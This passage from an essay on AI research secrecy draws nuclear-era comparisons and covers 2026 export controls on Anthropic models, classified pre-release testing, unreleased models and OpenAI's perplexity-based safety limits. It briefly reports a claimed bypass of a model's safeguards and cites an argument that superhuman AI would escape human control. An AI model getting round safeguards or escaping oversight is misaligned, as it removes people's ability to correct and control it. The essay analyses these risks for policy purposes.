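Licensing could still be too slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. With 60 days for comment, the process could take eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A rule about a new closed model could therefore take effect after a comparable model is already available to download. Congress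 could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, but the public would then have less chance to challenge a bad rule.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The first big American intervention used export law. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards for general use. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions.

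The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two novel legal claims behind the order: that an AI model falls under export controls, and that giving someone access to it counts as an export.

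Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over such a narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could not check the government's case because officials had not explained it.

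On 26 June the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the export controls. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

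The order withheld models but did not affect what people already knew about them. It worked within hours because Anthropic still controlled the weights. If the weights had been public, no order could have recalled them. The order also revealed that somebody had found a weakness worth looking for, much as the *Progressive* lawsuit confirmed Morland's article, though the recall of such widely used models could hardly have been hidden.

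### Secret tests and unreleased models

By August 2026 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of new models. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House would not disclose the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

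Hiding test questions is reasonable because a developer could train a model to pass them, and questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. Hiding the thresholds is harder to justify, because a small developer cannot tell whether its model would exceed a limit it hasn't seen, and voters cannot tell whether officials apply the limit evenly. Senator Moynihan described secrecy as hidden regulation, and that description fits this framework well. The framework had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

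Companies were also withholding models from release. In November 2026 HuffPost Greece summarized an Axios report that drew on more than twenty people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies reportedly had unreleased models much stronger than their public ones and could not yet give adequate assurances that releasing them widely would be safe. Some employees thought safeguards could contain the risks, while others wanted to stop training stronger models.

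Keeping a model inside a company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but it doesn't make the model safe. HuffPost Greece notes that unreleased models have been involved in some of the most serious AI security incidents, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People outside the company bear some of this risk without knowing that the model exists. Residents near Hanford were in a similar position in the 1940s, although the AI companies have disclosed some of these incidents.

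The companies published some of what their unreleased models produced. An OpenAI model reportedly contributed to hundreds of mathematical proofs, and an Anthropic mathematician presented a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians can check such a proof without access to the model, but checking it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

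### OpenAI's figures on its own progress

In late 2026 OpenAI published figures that competitors would normally have to guess. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave them in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay about how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is

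L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is eᴸ. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the right token a typical probability of 37%.

Pachocki says GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models began to show what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that he expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances in training could come as soon as 2027.

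He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. He admitted that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

This is almost the reverse of what Szilard wanted in 1939, when he tried to withhold the number of neutrons per fission. A rival could use either number to judge how promising the work is. But anyone could put the neutron number directly into a reactor calculation, whereas a rival can't work out from OpenAI's loss how OpenAI achieved it. Publishing first may also make an agreement easier. Joliot's team doubted in 1939 that other laboratories would wait, and a company that discloses its position gives the others some reason to believe it.

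Outsiders quickly found problems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. It also reports that Pachocki had set neither a first limit nor a date. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki had conceded both weaknesses. A developer could therefore make large advances without reaching a limit based on perplexity alone.

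### Three positions on restriction

The case for restricting dangerous research starts from the size of the possible harm. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI systems much more capable than people would probably escape human control and cause extinction, so governments should prepare to halt their development. Both work at MIRI, which campaigns for such a halt. Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, three years of published research would let a developer do with one chip what used to take about twenty. Restricting research is also easier to reverse than publishing it, because governments can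 lift an unnecessary restriction but can't withdraw a published method.

A restriction on AI research only works if somebody can enforce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers and search warrants to automated reviews of computer code. One of the more promising is to inspect large computing centres, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods, because many methods need testing at large scale. A secret group might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large centre to exploit it.

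Scher acknowledges that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. He estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. But if AI systems take over the research, a violator would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher also warns that governments could use the same surveillance for political repression. He leaves open which research to ban. The nuclear record suggests that this would be very hard to settle, since senators in 1946 tried to separate basic science from technical information and gave up.

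People who favour publishing for scrutiny can point first to the people already at risk. The most capable models belong to a few companies with strong commercial reasons to play down bad news, and nobody outside can check a safety claim without the evidence. Nuclear officials hid the plutonium injections and the contamination around Hanford partly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and companies have at least as much reason to fear both. If rivals will have similar models in a few months, secrecy mainly keeps the public, independent researchers and defenders ignorant while they could be preparing. The objections to Pachocki's measure are a small example of what outsiders can contribute. Publication also lets safety researchers at competing companies use one another's work, which matters more if Ord is right that there will be little time for such work at the end.

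This argument is strongest for capability findings, accidents and safety methods. It is weakest for the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because outsiders can study such a model under supervision without everyone getting a copy.

The third position is to restrict narrowly. Developers would protect the weights of the most dangerous models, filter the worst outputs and withhold a few specific methods, but publish nearly everything else. The National Research Council gave the Energy Department similar advice in 1995, and its reasoning applies to AI too, since people guard a short list better than a long one. The approach also fits Mark and Scher's reading of the First Amendment. It would let companies warn about a danger without supplying the means to cause it.

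It is hard to decide where narrow restriction should stop. A convincing test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may include answers that nobody should publish, and a method that makes models better at mathematics may also make them better at finding security flaws. Narrow restriction also depends on what the developers of open-weight models do. If one of them publishes a comparable model four months later, the restriction has delayed access by four months, and the value of that delay depends on whether anyone has fixed the vulnerable software or prepared other defences by then. Even so, narrow restriction requires much less secrecy than a general ban and would leave outsiders better able to notice when a restriction had become pointless.

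### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is still useful where the two differ, because the differences can show why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. Several of these differences are directly relevant to publication.

In 1939, Szilard had to persuade only a handful of laboratories to stay quiet. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them do is 48% with seven laboratories and 12% with twenty. AI research has more participants in more countries, and some of them publish model weights as a business strategy. A voluntary agreement to withhold methods is therefore less likely to work than the 1939 plan was, though one covering only the few companies with the largest models might still work.

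Fermi and Szilard risked losing credit to the French by not publishing, whereas an AI company protects its lead by hiding its training methods. The company also earns money by releasing models, so it has commercial reasons both to keep its methods secret and to release models hastily. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is hiding a method because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

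Much of the apparent success of nuclear secrecy came from physical bottlenecks. A country with a perfect bomb design still needed years to produce the uranium or plutonium. The largest AI training runs have a similar bottleneck in advanced chips, which officials can count and track. Small experiments don't have this bottleneck, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

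AI models differ from nuclear weapons most in how easily they can be copied. British scientists who had helped design the first bombs needed five years to build their own, partly because the practical skill wasn't in the documents. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the skill that went into training it, so guarding weights is worth more than guarding bomb blueprints was. It may also be harder. Scher doubts that company security could keep out a well-resourced government.

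Independent discovery limits secrecy in both fields. Nuclear secrecy probably delayed a capable industrial state's bomb by one to three years, whereas Epoch's estimate suggests that keeping weights closed delays general access to similar abilities by about four months. The two figures are not strictly comparable. Open-weight developers may be catching up partly by reading published research, so the lag could grow if everyone stopped publishing. Epoch can also compare only models that outsiders have tested, and the lag behind unreleased models may be longer. Its estimate is also an average, and a single dangerous ability might become generally available much earlier or later.

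Silence reveals less now than it did in 1942, when Flerov noticed that American fission papers had stopped. AI companies routinely keep their methods secret, so a missing paper is weak evidence of a breakthrough. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made a breakthrough, and expects silence 90% of the time after a breakthrough and 80% of the time without one, silence raises the estimate only to 22%. A company reveals much more when it publishes hundreds of proofs from a model nobody else can use. Rivals learn from the proofs roughly what the model can do, while the public still has to rely on the company, or on its worried employees, to learn whether the model is safe.
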